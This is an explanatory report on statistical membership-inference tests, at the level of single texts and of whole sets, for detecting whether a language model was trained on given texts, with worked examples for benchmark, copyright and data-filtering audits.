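# Set-Level and Instance-Level Statistical Tests for Detecting What a Model Was Trained On

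## What the tests ask, and the statistics they use

Developers train language models on very large bodies of text, and most no longer publish it. OpenAI released no information about the training data of GPT-4, and Meta described the data behind its first LLaMA model but not the data behind LLaMA 2, as Meeus, Jain and colleagues (2024) recount in *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*. An outsider can still test whether a model was trained on a particular text, because training leaves a small trace in how the model responds to that text. Researchers call this membership inference. The idea comes from genetics, where Homer and colleagues used statistical tests to work out whether one person's DNA was part of a mixture. Shokri and colleagues later applied it to machine learning.

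Three auditors might each need to know what a model was trained on. The first maintains a safety benchmark, a set of 1,000 questions for measuring how models handle dangerous requests, and suspects that the questions have leaked into a model's training data. If they have, a good score may reflect only memory of the questions. The second represents a novelist and has the text of all the novelist's books. The third has to check a developer's claim that it filtered hazardous biology papers out of the training data.

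Each of them has a question about a set: the benchmark, the novels, or the list of papers. The oldest tests, and most tests today, are designed for a single text. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* and found that most studies used passages of 256 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is less than a page of a novel. With such a test, a benchmark auditor who got a reliable result for one question would still have 999 left to test.

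### Why training leaves a trace

A language model takes in a run of tokens and puts out a probability for every token that could come next. During training, the developer's software runs the model over text and keeps adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the tokens that really came next get a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a text of n tokens,

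loss = −(1/n) × [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(tₙ)]

where p(tₖ) is the probability the model gave to the k-th token in view of the tokens before it. If three tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.30) / 3, or 1.46. Raise the probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 and it falls to 1.11.

Training a model on a text lowers its loss on that text by more than a general improvement in its English would. So a text from the training data tends to have a lower loss than a comparable text from outside it.

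In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much training on a document raises the probability a model gives it. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published the model's training data and the order of its training. They matched pairs of documents on source, length and difficulty, randomly chose one from each pair, and re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of the training with the chosen documents swapped in. For documents new to the model, a single exposure raised the log-probability by 0.0221 per token relative to the partner left out, making each token about 2% more probable. The effect is real but varied widely across pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.0309, larger than the effect itself.

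Loss also depends on how predictable a text is. Legal boilerplate has a low loss and a list of chemical names has a high one, whether or not the developer trained on them. A membership score is any number computed from the model's response to one text and meant to differ between texts inside and outside the training data. Banaei and colleagues found that scores computed from the model alone rank documents mainly by how difficult they are to predict. Much of the work on membership scores has gone into removing the effect of this difficulty.

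Training also happens in stages. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OLMo 2 was pre-trained on web pages, code and papers, then mid-trained on a smaller, more select mixture, and then post-trained on instructions and feedback. Text from any stage counts as training data, so if a developer says it filtered its pre-training data, the biology auditor still has to ask about mid-training and post-training.

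### Members, non-members and units

A text is a member if it was in the model's training data and a non-member otherwise. An instance-level test produces a result for one text, while a set-level test produces a single result for a whole collection. Studies differ in what they count as one text, so this report uses a fixed scale of units. The definitions of sequence and document below follow Meeus, Shilov and colleagues. The first three sizes come from *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024), which used the Pile, a large public collection of text for training models.

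| Unit | What it is | Typical size | In the three audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | An unbroken run of tokens from one document | 43 tokens for an average sentence | A benchmark question, a paragraph of a novel |
| Document | A complete text from one identifiable source | About 14,000 tokens | A novel, a biology paper |
| Collection | A set of texts that the auditor chooses | About 1.4 million tokens for 100 documents | The benchmark, the novelist's works, the list of papers |
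| Corpus | Everything the developer trained on | About 4 trillion tokens for OLMo 2 1B | Hidden from all three |

Extending a finding from a passage to the whole work requires an inference. If one paragraph of a novel was in the training data, the whole novel may have been too, or the paragraph may have come from a review that quoted it.

This is part of a wider problem. Text on the internet repeats itself, so a non-member can still share text with the training data. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, took passages from the Pile's test set, which are non-members by any ordinary definition, and searched for their seven-word runs in the training set. On average, the training set contained 32.5% of the runs from Wikipedia passages, 41.0% of those from biomedical papers on PubMed Central, and 76.9% of those from computer code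 on GitHub.

Paraphrase causes the opposite confusion. Someone worried about a leaked launch date cares just as much about "Q2 2025 release" as about "Product launch in Q2, 2025", but the tests respond to wording. Duan and colleagues altered passages that were members and applied a loss threshold loose enough to flag 10% of ordinary non-members. It flagged none of the passages when they replaced a single random token, and between 2% and 3% when they replaced 5% of the tokens with others of similar meaning.

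A model can recite a text without having trained on an exact copy of it, so a recitation test could mislead an auditor who uses it in place of scores. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model, gathered the 50-token passages it could complete word for word, deleted every exact copy from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages, and every such passage they looked up had near-duplicates left in the data. Deleting anything that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage cut the figure to about 1%, and more of the remaining completions were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

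Researchers therefore have to decide how much overlap with the training data makes a text a member, and their thresholds differ. Shi and colleagues accept a text as a non-member if fewer than 20% of its 13-grams (runs of thirteen consecutive units) occur in the training corpus. Banaei and colleagues rejected candidates that shared a verbatim run of 40 words or more. Neither rule would catch a benchmark question that someone had reworded on a forum. The biology auditor probably faces the hardest case, since a developer can honestly delete every paper on the list and still train on review articles that restate the methods. Auditors need to define membership before running a test, or they won't know what a positive result refers to.

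### A hypothesis test in numbers

Suppose the benchmark auditor had written 20 pairs of similar questions while creating the benchmark, tossed a coin for each pair to choose which question to publish, and kept the other private. When a new model comes out, the auditor computes its loss on all 40 questions.

The null hypothesis is the assumption that the test tries to reject, here that the developer did not train on the published questions. If it holds, the two questions in a pair differ only by the coin toss, so the published one has the lower loss with probability one half. The auditor finds that the published question has the lower loss in 15 of 20 pairs. A fair coin gives 15 or more heads in 20 tosses 2.1% of the time, so the p-value is 0.021. In general, a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, given the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions.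 Stark (2016) interprets a small p-value to mean that either the explanation under test is wrong, or it is right and something unlikely happened.

Say the auditor decided beforehand to report a leak if the published question had the lower loss in 15 or more pairs. This rule has a false-positive rate of 2.1%, meaning that an auditor using it would accuse 2.1% of innocent developers. Lowering the threshold to 14 would raise that rate to 5.8%. The rule's power is how often it detects a leak when the developer did train on the questions, which depends on how strongly training affects the loss. If training gives the published question the lower loss in 80% of pairs, the power is 80%. At 65% of pairs it drops to 25%, and at 55% to less than 6%.

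Researchers also use a measure closely related to those percentages, the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores as more member-like than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Shi and colleagues ran 18 instance-level methods on OLMo 2 models of four sizes, and the best method averaged 0.68.

An AUC summarises performance over every possible threshold, including ones no auditor would use, so it can overstate how good a test is. Banaei and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.767, but they had something no real auditor has, a twin model trained on the same data except for the swapped-in documents. At a 1% false-positive rate, the same method caught only 3.8% of members. In tests of a single text, this share is also called the true-positive rate. Accusing a developer requires a low false-positive rate, and the AUC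 is close to useless for judging how well a test performs at one.

### What a p-value is not

The auditor calculated the p-value of 0.021 by assuming that the developer is innocent, so it is not a 2.1% chance that the developer is innocent. *The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), issued for the American Statistical Association, explains that a p-value is a statement about data in relation to an explanation and "is not a statement about the explanation itself".

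The probability that a positive result is correct depends on how common training data is among the items tested, as well as on the test's error rates. Banaei and colleagues calculated this probability for single documents, using the rule that catches 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. If 2 in every 1,000 documents tested are members, fewer than 1% of the documents the rule flags are members. If half of the documents tested are members, 79% of the flagged documents are members, though the false-positive rate is still 1%.

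A large p-value also does not show that the data were absent from training. If the published questions had won only 12 of the biology auditor's 20 pairs, the p-value would have been 0.25. But if training on the questions produces a 65% win rate, this test misses the training three times in four. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a catalogue of common misreadings, note that a large p-value means only that the data are not unusual under the null hypothesis, and that the data may fit many other hypotheses as well or better.

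Greenland and colleagues also point out that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once. This matters for set-level tests because most auditors can't rely on a coin flip to make the two sets alike, as it did for the published and private questions in the example. Instead, they compare the suspect set with a comparison set of texts they know to be non-members, which may differ in date or style. With 1,000 questions, a slight difference in style can produce a tiny p-value even if the model was not trained on the suspect set. Selective reporting can also produce false positives. If an auditor tries ten independent scores on a model that was not trained on the suspect set, each at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one comes up positive.

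### What each level of access permits

Some tests need only the text a model generates, which is all that some auditors can see. To test a single passage, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) gives the model the passage's opening, samples many continuations and measures how much they overlap with the real one. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) tests a whole set. It collects responses from reference models never trained on the set and from copies fine-tuned on it, then checks which group the suspect model resembles more.

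An auditor who has token probabilities can compute the loss, which most membership scores are based on. In *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models* (2024), set-level versions of older scores did worse on some models, probably because only some of the token probabilities were available.

An auditor with access to the weights (the model's parameters) can also observe the model's internal responses, compute its gradients (how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly), and fine-tune it. The names for these levels of access are inconsistent. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues call them no-box, black-box and white-box, while Shi and colleagues call access to token probabilities grey-box.

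An auditor who has the training corpus hardly needs statistics. Shi and colleagues indexed OLMo 2's full corpus with infini-gram, a tool for finding runs of words in very large bodies of text, and looked up their candidates. An auditor doing this still has to decide what counts as a near-duplicate, but doesn't have to infer whether a text was in the corpus. Researchers therefore try out their tests on open models like OLMo 2, where they can check the answers.

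### Which text, or something in the set

Both kinds of test are called membership inference, and Banaei and colleagues fairly complain that the name covers two questions that need very different amounts of evidence. The tests also give different answers. An instance-level test, when it works, identifies the specific text that was in the training data. A set-level test, as in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), has the null hypothesis that the developer did not use the suspect set. Rejecting it establishes that something in the set was in the training data, but not which texts or how many.

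More data does not fix this, because pooling the scores discards information about where the signal came from. Banaei and colleagues found that the average effect on a document grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of times it appears in training, up to the 32 copies they tried. If benchmark questions behave the same way, leaking 100 questions from a 1,000-question benchmark ten times each would shift the benchmark's average as much as leaking all 1,000 once.

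A set-level positive gives the benchmark auditor enough reason to distrust the model's score, though it does not show which questions to replace. The novelist's auditor would learn that at least one of the books, or long stretches of one, was probably in the training data, which may not be enough for a legal claim about a particular title. The biology auditor needs the least detail, because a developer's claim to have removed every paper on a list is false if any one of them stayed in. The auditor can show that without knowing which paper it was, provided the signal did not come from a review article that restated the work.

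## Testing one text at a time

An auditor can test a single benchmark question, or one paragraph of a novel, using only the model's loss on it. The simplest rule, which Yeom and colleagues proposed in 2018, counts a text as a member of the training data if its loss is below a threshold. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested this rule on an image classifier trained on half of a set of 50,000 pictures. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, slightly worse than guessing. Among the 1% with the highest loss, every picture was a non-member. A high loss was therefore good evidence that a picture was not in the training data, but a low loss mostly meant that the picture was easy to classify.

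### Correcting for difficulty

Later scores still use the loss, or the token probabilities behind it, but try to remove the part that comes from the text's difficulty. *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2025) describes eleven scores. The best known differ mainly in the baseline they use for comparison.

The cheapest yardstick is zlib, an ordinary file compressor:

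zlib score = loss(x) / size of x after compression

A passage that repeats one sentence ten times has a low loss under any language model, whether or not the developer trained on it. To correct for this, the test divides the loss by the text's zlib-compressed size, and a low score points to membership. The repetitive passage compresses to very little, so the division brings its score back up. But zlib only finds repeated strings, so the correction misses text such as a famous proverb, which is easy for a language model to predict but contains no repetition.

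Min-K% deals with a different weakness. An unseen text is more likely to contain a few tokens that the model finds very improbable, and an average over the whole passage can bury them. Min-K% averages only the worst ones:

Min-K%(x) = average of log p(t) over the k% of tokens in x with the lowest p(t)

A model might give every token in one ten-token passage a probability of 0.3, and in another give eight tokens a probability of 0.6 and two tokens 0.02. The losses would be nearly the same, at 1.20 and 1.19. With k set to 20, Min-K% would be −1.20 for the first passage and −3.91 for the second, so the first would look much more like a member.

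Some tokens are improbable only because many different words could have come next. A refinement called Min-K%++ allows for this by replacing each log p(t) with

(log p(t) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a token drawn from the model's own predictions at that point.

Mattern and colleagues used altered copies of the text itself as the yardstick:

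neighbour score = average loss on the altered copies − loss(x)

A copy of a text with a few words swapped for synonyms should be about as hard for a model to predict as the original. If the original has a much lower loss, the model may have learned its exact wording. But an author's own word often fits better than the synonym, so a text outside the training data can also have a lower loss than its copies.

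The last yardstick is a second model:

reference score = second model's loss on x − target model's loss on x

A model trained on similar data, but not on x, gives a far better estimate of how hard x is to predict than a file compressor does. But the auditor has to find such a model and know that its developer did not train it on x. Chen and colleagues left the reference-model score out of their tests on OLMo because they knew of no research on a suitable reference model.

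Chen and colleagues ran 5,760 experiments for most of the scores, varying the subject matter, the length of the texts and the size of the model. Most of the AUCs fell between 0.50 and 0.52. Min-K%++ was one of the better scores, and even it passed 0.55 in fewer than a tenth of the experiments. There were exceptions, including an AUC of 0.92 for one method on one set of texts, which may explain why some papers report success and others failure. An auditor can't know in advance which case applies, and trying every score until one works is selective reporting, which produces false positives. The best threshold also changed with the model's size and the subject matter, so an auditor can't tune a threshold on an open model and then use it on a closed one.

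Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* describes CAMIA, a 2025 score that takes context into account, and reports that it nearly doubles the detection accuracy of earlier methods. Still, none of these scores measures the loss the model would have had on the text without training on it, which is what the auditor wants to know.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues designed the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, to estimate this. It is called an "attack" because the method comes from privacy research, where the person running the test is the adversary.

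1. Draw many training sets from the same kind of data the developer used, and include the text in half of them.
2. Train a model on each set, matching the target model's design and training as closely as possible. These are the reference models, or shadow models.
3. Compute each reference model's score on the text. For classifiers, Carlini and colleagues take the probability p of the correct label and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), because the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
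4. Fit one normal distribution to the scores of the models that trained on the text (IN) and another to the scores of those that did not (OUT).
5. Compute the target model's score s and compare how well each distribution accounts for it:

Λ = density of s under IN / density of s under OUT

The auditor calls the text a member if Λ is above a threshold. This rule is based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that thresholding a likelihood ratio gives the most powerful test at any chosen false-positive rate. The lemma applies to the full distributions over trained models, which nobody can compute. LiRA reduces each model to a single number and assumes a bell curve, so it approximates the best test.

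Suppose the novelist's auditor does this for one paragraph. The IN models have an average loss of 2.95 on it and the OUT models 3.00, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. The target model's loss is 2.93, which is about 2.5 times as likely under IN as under OUT. This is mild evidence of membership. To keep the false-positive rate at 1%, the auditor would have to flag only losses below 2.884, and only 9% of models that trained on the paragraph have a loss that low. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share drops to 2%. The test has a respectable-looking AUC of 0.76 despite these low detection rates.

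Carlini and colleagues use another example to explain why they judge tests by their true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. One hypothetical test identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time for anyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first exposes some people completely, while the second is worthless.

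By this standard, LiRA was a large advance. With 256 reference models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and 27.6% on the harder CIFAR-100, while the loss rule detected none on either. The gain was much smaller on text. LiRA detected 1.4% of members when Carlini and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia sentences for 20 passes, which is far more repetition than a large model's training data usually gets.

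If each text goes into a random half of the training sets, the same reference models can be used to test every text. An offline version uses only OUT models and measures how unusual the target's score would be for a non-member. It needs no extra training for new texts, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it catches at most 20% fewer members than the best full version.

Even so, LiRA is impractical for most audits of large language models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) calls it the gold standard for high-precision inference but notes that the need for hundreds of reference models limits its use. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) likewise names retraining as the main obstacle to routine audits with reference models. Step 1 is also difficult for outside auditors because it requires data similar to the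 developer's, which they cannot see.

### Why language models are harder

Duan and colleagues tested the less compute-intensive scores on models trained on the Pile, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In most settings, the scores barely beat random guessing. The researchers give two explanations. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of text and show the model most of it only once or a few times, so any one passage has little effect. Members and non-members also overlap heavily in wording.

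Model size also affects detection, though researchers disagree about how. Some earlier work suggested that membership is harder to detect in larger models, but Chen and colleagues found the reverse on OLMo and on Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile. They suggest that a small model can't learn much of a huge corpus, so it handles most members like text it wasn't trained on. They also say that a strong enough model might fit unseen text so well that the gap between members and unseen text closes again.

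These results left open whether the tests were poor or there was no signal to detect. Nobody had run a test as strong as LiRA on a language model pre-trained at close to a realistic scale. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did so in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, using more than 4,000 reference models. They trained GPT-2-style models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on subsets of C4, a public collection of web text. For each experiment, they fixed a pool of texts and trained every model on a random half of it, so members and non-members differed only by chance.

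They first checked how many reference models the attack needs. Going from 1 to 8 IN models raised the AUC by 13.3%, going from 8 to 64 raised it by another 7.6%, and going from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%. For most experiments they used 128 reference models, 64 of each kind. They then attacked models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, seeing each token once, which is a common way to get the best performance from a given amount of compute.

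| Parameters in the target model | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

There is a signal, but it is weak and doesn't grow steadily with model size. Hayes and colleagues had to change the training recipe to get past 0.7. A 44-million-parameter model reached 0.744 when they trained it on half the data twice, against 0.620 when they trained it on all the data once. In another run, ten passes over the data raised a 140-million-parameter model's score from 0.573 to 0.797. When they held the amount of data fixed, larger models did leak more.

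Hayes and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on what tests that use less compute could achieve in the same setting. Their implications for current commercial models are less clear. Such models have many more parameters, which should help the auditor, but developers also train them on far more text per parameter. For example, OLMo 2 1B was trained on about 4,000 tokens per parameter, 200 times the ratio in these experiments. A passage that appears dozens of times in the training data should be easier to detect than these figures suggest.

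### Verdicts that change when the model is retrained

An AUC is an average over many texts, but an auditor has to defend a verdict on one. When Hayes and colleagues repeated the attack with different random seeds, which change things like the order of the training data, many individual verdicts flipped. For many members, the chance of a correct verdict was statistically indistinguishable from that of a coin toss. Texts used late in training were easier to detect, and longer texts often were too.

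The most confident verdicts were more accurate, but many were still wrong. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in a 140-million-parameter model's training data, 713 were in it and 287 were not.

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found similar instability in models for images and shopping records. At very low false-positive rates, the set of items that LiRA flagged changed substantially from one training run to the next, though the ranking of items was more stable. They also set the threshold from the reference models alone, as a real auditor must, whereas earlier evaluations had often tuned it on the target model using knowledge of which items were in the training data. The resulting false-positive rate differed from the one they had aimed for, which matters to anyone who plans to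 quote an error rate to a court or regulator. Standard precautions against overfitting (when a model fits its training examples much better than new ones) weakened the attack further.

Newer attacks have mostly made the test cheaper or more precise. A method called RMIA needs far fewer reference models than LiRA. It counts how many ordinary texts z the text x beats on the ratio p(x | model) / p(x), where p(x) is the average probability that the reference models give to x. Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, replace the count with a continuous quantity:

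score = log [p(x | model) / p(x)] + D

where D measures how far the model's probabilities for the ordinary texts differ from the reference models' average. This beat RMIA on tables, images and text. For a single model and a fixed set of ordinary texts, D is the same for every x, so the ranking of texts depends only on the first term. That term is the reference score from earlier, with several reference models in place of one.

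Tao and Shokri's other idea, which may matter more to auditors, is to compute a separate score for each of the k − 1 predictions in a passage of k tokens. In the passages with the highest overall scores, GPT-2 models fine-tuned on text containing personal details had mostly memorised words that were not private, so a high score for a whole passage does not show that the model learned the part someone cares about.

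### Non-members that resemble members

LiRA's OUT models represent the case where the developer did not train on the text. They don't cover a common situation, where the developer trained on a very similar text but not on this one.

*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes a hypothetical court case. An auditor shows a judge a list of pictures that a test has identified as training data, along with evidence that the test has a very low false-positive rate. The developer then collects similar pictures that everyone agrees the model was not trained on, and runs the auditor's test on them. If the test flags many of these too, the judge has reason to dismiss the case.

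To test this defence, Rezaei and Liu took the pictures that a test most confidently called members and searched a separate public collection for unseen pictures that the model represented most similarly. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, LiRA's false-positive rate was about 100 times higher on these lookalikes than on ordinary non-members, rising from 0.011% to about 1.1%, which a judge might still accept. When they slightly altered unseen pictures to make the model represent them like members, LiRA's false-positive rate on a CIFAR-100 classifier rose from 0.03% to about 11%. They conclude that these tests can identify the kind of picture a model has memorised but cannot reliably pick out the exact picture, and that investigators should use them as leads rather than proof.

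The problem is far worse for news articles, which newspapers routinely reprint with small changes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned copies of Pythia-2.8B on news stories, then ran LiRA on articles that were absent from the training data but had near-copies in it. They set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate in the usual way, with reference models trained on neither the article nor its near-copies. LiRA flagged 99.7% of the absent articles as members. Scores that need less computation also failed. With thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate, Min-K% flagged 97% of the absent articles and comparison with altered copies flagged 58%. For articles with no near-copies, the false-positive rate stayed close to or below the target.

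This looks at odds with Duan and colleagues' finding that changing one token of a member was enough to hide it. Differences between the two experiments probably explain the conflict. Duan and colleagues inserted random tokens, which raise the loss because they don't fit the context, and tested pre-trained models, where the signal was already faint. The news articles were natural text, and fine-tuning leaves a much stronger trace. The rate for near-copies in pre-training data may therefore be well below 99.7%.

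Liu and colleagues (2026) also show how near-copies affect an audit as a whole. If a is the false-positive rate for non-members without near-copies in the training data, b is the rate for those with them, and π is the share of non-members that have them, then

actual false-positive rate = (1 − π) × a + π × b

With a at 1%, b at 99.7% and near-copies for only one non-member in ten, the actual rate is nearly 11%.

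One remedy is to include the near-copies when training the reference models, but the auditor has to find them first. For articles with eight near-copies, a test designed for a 5% false-positive rate had a rate of 70% when the auditor accounted for only one of them, 19% with two and 6% with four. Removing close duplicates from the training data did not solve the problem either, because the remaining looser copies still caused false positives. The false-positive rate was lower, at 10%, when the training data contained only paraphrases that shared almost no phrases with the article, but this was still twice the intended level.

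The same scores reached an AUC of 0.98 on the broader task of separating models that had seen some version of an article from models that had seen none. This may be enough for the biology auditor, since a near-copy of a hazardous paper is presumably as dangerous as the original. The result is less useful to the novelist's auditor, because a licensed excerpt could explain it.

### When few of the candidates are members

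When members are rare, most accusations can be false, as the calculation by Banaei and colleagues showed. Suppose 1% of 10,000 candidates are members, and a test catches 5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, which is good for testing a single passage on a language model. The test flags 5 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so only 5 of the 104 accusations, or about 5%, are right.

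In general, if r is the share of candidates that are members,

share of accusations that are right = (r × power) / (r × power + (1 − r) × false-positive rate)

If r is 1%, a test's power must be almost 900 times its false-positive rate for nine in ten accusations to be correct. A test that catches 5% of members would therefore need a false-positive rate below 0.006%.

Researchers usually test attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes the attacks look more accurate than they would if members were rarer. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), Rezaei and Liu ran one attack on an image classifier and changed only the mix of candidates. 87% of the accusations were right when there were five members for every non-member, but 21% were right when there were five non-members for every member. Hayes and colleagues also used an even mix when they found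 that 713 of the top 1,000 texts were members. If 1% of their candidates had been members, about 2% of the accusations at the same threshold would have been right.

The auditor rarely knows r. It may be high for a popular benchmark that has been on the web for years and close to zero for an unpublished manuscript. Texts in a collection also tend to be included in the training data or left out together. If a developer's crawler found the file containing the benchmark, it probably collected all 1,000 questions, so realistically the training data may contain either almost none of them or almost all.

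### Limiting the share of false accusations

When an auditor tests many texts and wants to name the members, the sensible thing to limit is the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accusations that are wrong. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, show how to do this on top of an existing membership score. The auditor needs a group of known non-members and starts by computing a p-value for each candidate:

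p = (1 + number of known non-members that look at least as member-like) / (1 + number of known non-members)

The auditor then sorts the n candidates from the smallest p-value to the largest. If the candidate in position m has p-value p, then accusing every candidate up to that position should produce about n × p false accusations out of m. The adjusted p-value is this ratio, n × p / m, or the lowest ratio at any later position if that is smaller. The auditor accuses only the candidates whose adjusted p-value is below a chosen limit, such as 10%. Benjamini and Hochberg published this correction in 1995 for scientists testing many hypotheses at once.

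In the example with 10,000 candidates, 104 have p-values of 0.01 or less. The ratio is 10,000 × 0.01 / 104, or 96%, so the auditor would accuse nobody at that cut-off. The auditor did not need to know that only 1% of the candidates were members, because the number of small p-values already reflects it. But the correction cannot make a weak test stronger. For most language models, the list of accusations will probably be empty, which does not mean that there were no members.

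The guarantee depends on the known non-members and the unseen candidates being exchangeable, meaning that only chance decides which texts are in which group. If the known non-members are newer or in a different style, the p-values are wrong, and so is everything computed from them. Near-copies cause the same problem unless they are as common among the known non-members as among the candidates. The scores behind the p-values must also be comparable between the two groups, which is hard to ensure when the auditor relies on stand-ins for the target model. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 with LiRA, half of the candidates were non-members and the limit on the false discovery rate was 15%. Under their theorem, the rate should have been at most 7.5%. They measured 14.5%, which is within the limit but nearly double the theorem's bound.

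The correction also requires many known non-members. Suppose the benchmark auditor has 20 private questions, held back by coin toss, and wants to know which of the 1,000 published ones leaked. With 20 non-members, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. To flag even one question at a 10% limit, the auditor would need at least 477 published questions to score as more member-like than every private one.

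## How much evidence pooling adds

A membership score with an AUC of 0.55 detects a single leaked benchmark question about 7% of the time at a 5% false-positive rate. If the developer trained on the whole benchmark, an auditor can average the same score over 400 of its questions, compare that with the average for 400 unseen questions, and detect the leak about 80% of the time. Averaging helps because the noise differs from one question to the next and mostly cancels out, while training shifts all the scores in the same direction.

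### From a weak score to a strong test

Suppose the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of the same width, and let d be the gap between their averages in standard deviations. For a randomly chosen member and non-member, the difference between their scores averages d and has a standard deviation of √2. The member therefore has the higher score with probability

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* derives the same formula for telling people with a medical condition from people without it. An AUC of 0.55 corresponds to a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations.

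Now compare the average score of n suspect texts with that of n known non-members. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(2/n), which shrinks as n grows. To keep the false-positive rate at 5%, the auditor reports training only if the difference exceeds 1.645 × √(2/n). To have 80% power, the true gap d must lie a further 0.842 × √(2/n) above that threshold. Solving for n gives

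n = 2 × (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² / d²

where α is the false-positive rate, 1 − β is the power, and the two z values here are 1.645 and 0.842.

| AUC for one text | Gap d | Texts per set, 5% false-positive rate | Texts per set, 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.358 | 97 | 241 |
| 0.55 | 0.178 | 392 | 979 |
| 0.52 | 0.071 | 2,460 | 6,150 |
| 0.51 | 0.035 | 9,840 | 24,600 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of texts needed, so an auditor needs more than 7,000 extra texts per set if the AUC is 0.51 rather than 0.52. Lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.1% requires a smaller increase, to two and a half times as many texts, whereas a single-text test with an AUC of 0.55 would detect only about 0.2% of members at the stricter rate.

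Scores that are weak evidence about single texts are therefore more useful when pooled. A test that pooled the likelihood-ratio scores computed by Hayes and colleagues would need about 440 texts per set at their lowest AUC, 0.547, and about 23 at their highest, 0.699.

The comparison set has to grow too. With m suspect texts and n₀ known non-members, the precision depends on 1 / (1/m + 1/n₀), which is always less than n₀. If the benchmark auditor holds 20 private questions and compares plain averages, no number of published questions will give 80% power for a score with an AUC below about 0.65. Pairing published questions with private ones helps, because subtracting one score from the other removes the difficulty they share. If paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of texts the auditor needs.

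Puerto and colleagues measured the effect of pooling on Pythia-6.9B by combining several scores for each paragraph and then comparing whole collections of 500 documents:

| Source | AUC for a paragraph | AUC for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.528 | 0.943 |
| Wikipedia | 0.523 | 0.844 |
| Hacker News | 0.511 | 0.709 |

The Hacker News figure varied widely between runs. Pooling helped little when the paragraph AUC was below about 0.51 or when documents had only three paragraphs. Detecting fine-tuning takes far fewer texts. For a model fine-tuned to answer questions with step-by-step reasoning, the AUC was 0.793 for a single question and 0.993 for sets of 20.

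Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert's *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) evaluated dataset inference, a pooled test, on four portions of the Pile with at least 1,000 texts in the final comparison. In Pythia models of four sizes, the test detected training on three of the portions but missed the fourth, web pages from Common Crawl, every time. Puerto and colleagues had measured a paragraph AUC of 0.50 on that portion, which is no better than chance. Averaging cannot recover a signal that the scores don't contain, and it doesn't remove a mismatch between the suspect set and the comparison set.

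### When only part of the set leaked

The table's numbers apply when every text in the suspect set is a member. If only a fraction q are members, the average shifts by q × d, and the required number of texts grows by a factor of 1/q². At an AUC of 0.55, testing a set that is 10% members requires about 39,000 suspect texts and as many comparison texts, and most benchmarks have fewer than 39,000 texts.

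With 1,000 published questions and 1,000 unseen ones, the benchmark auditor can detect a complete leak using a score with an AUC of only 0.53. If only 100 of the published questions had leaked, the score would need an AUC of 0.78. Puerto and colleagues found that their test also weakened when they mixed non-members into collections of fine-tuning questions. It still identified the collections as training data when a fifth of the questions were non-members, but was right only half the time when half were.

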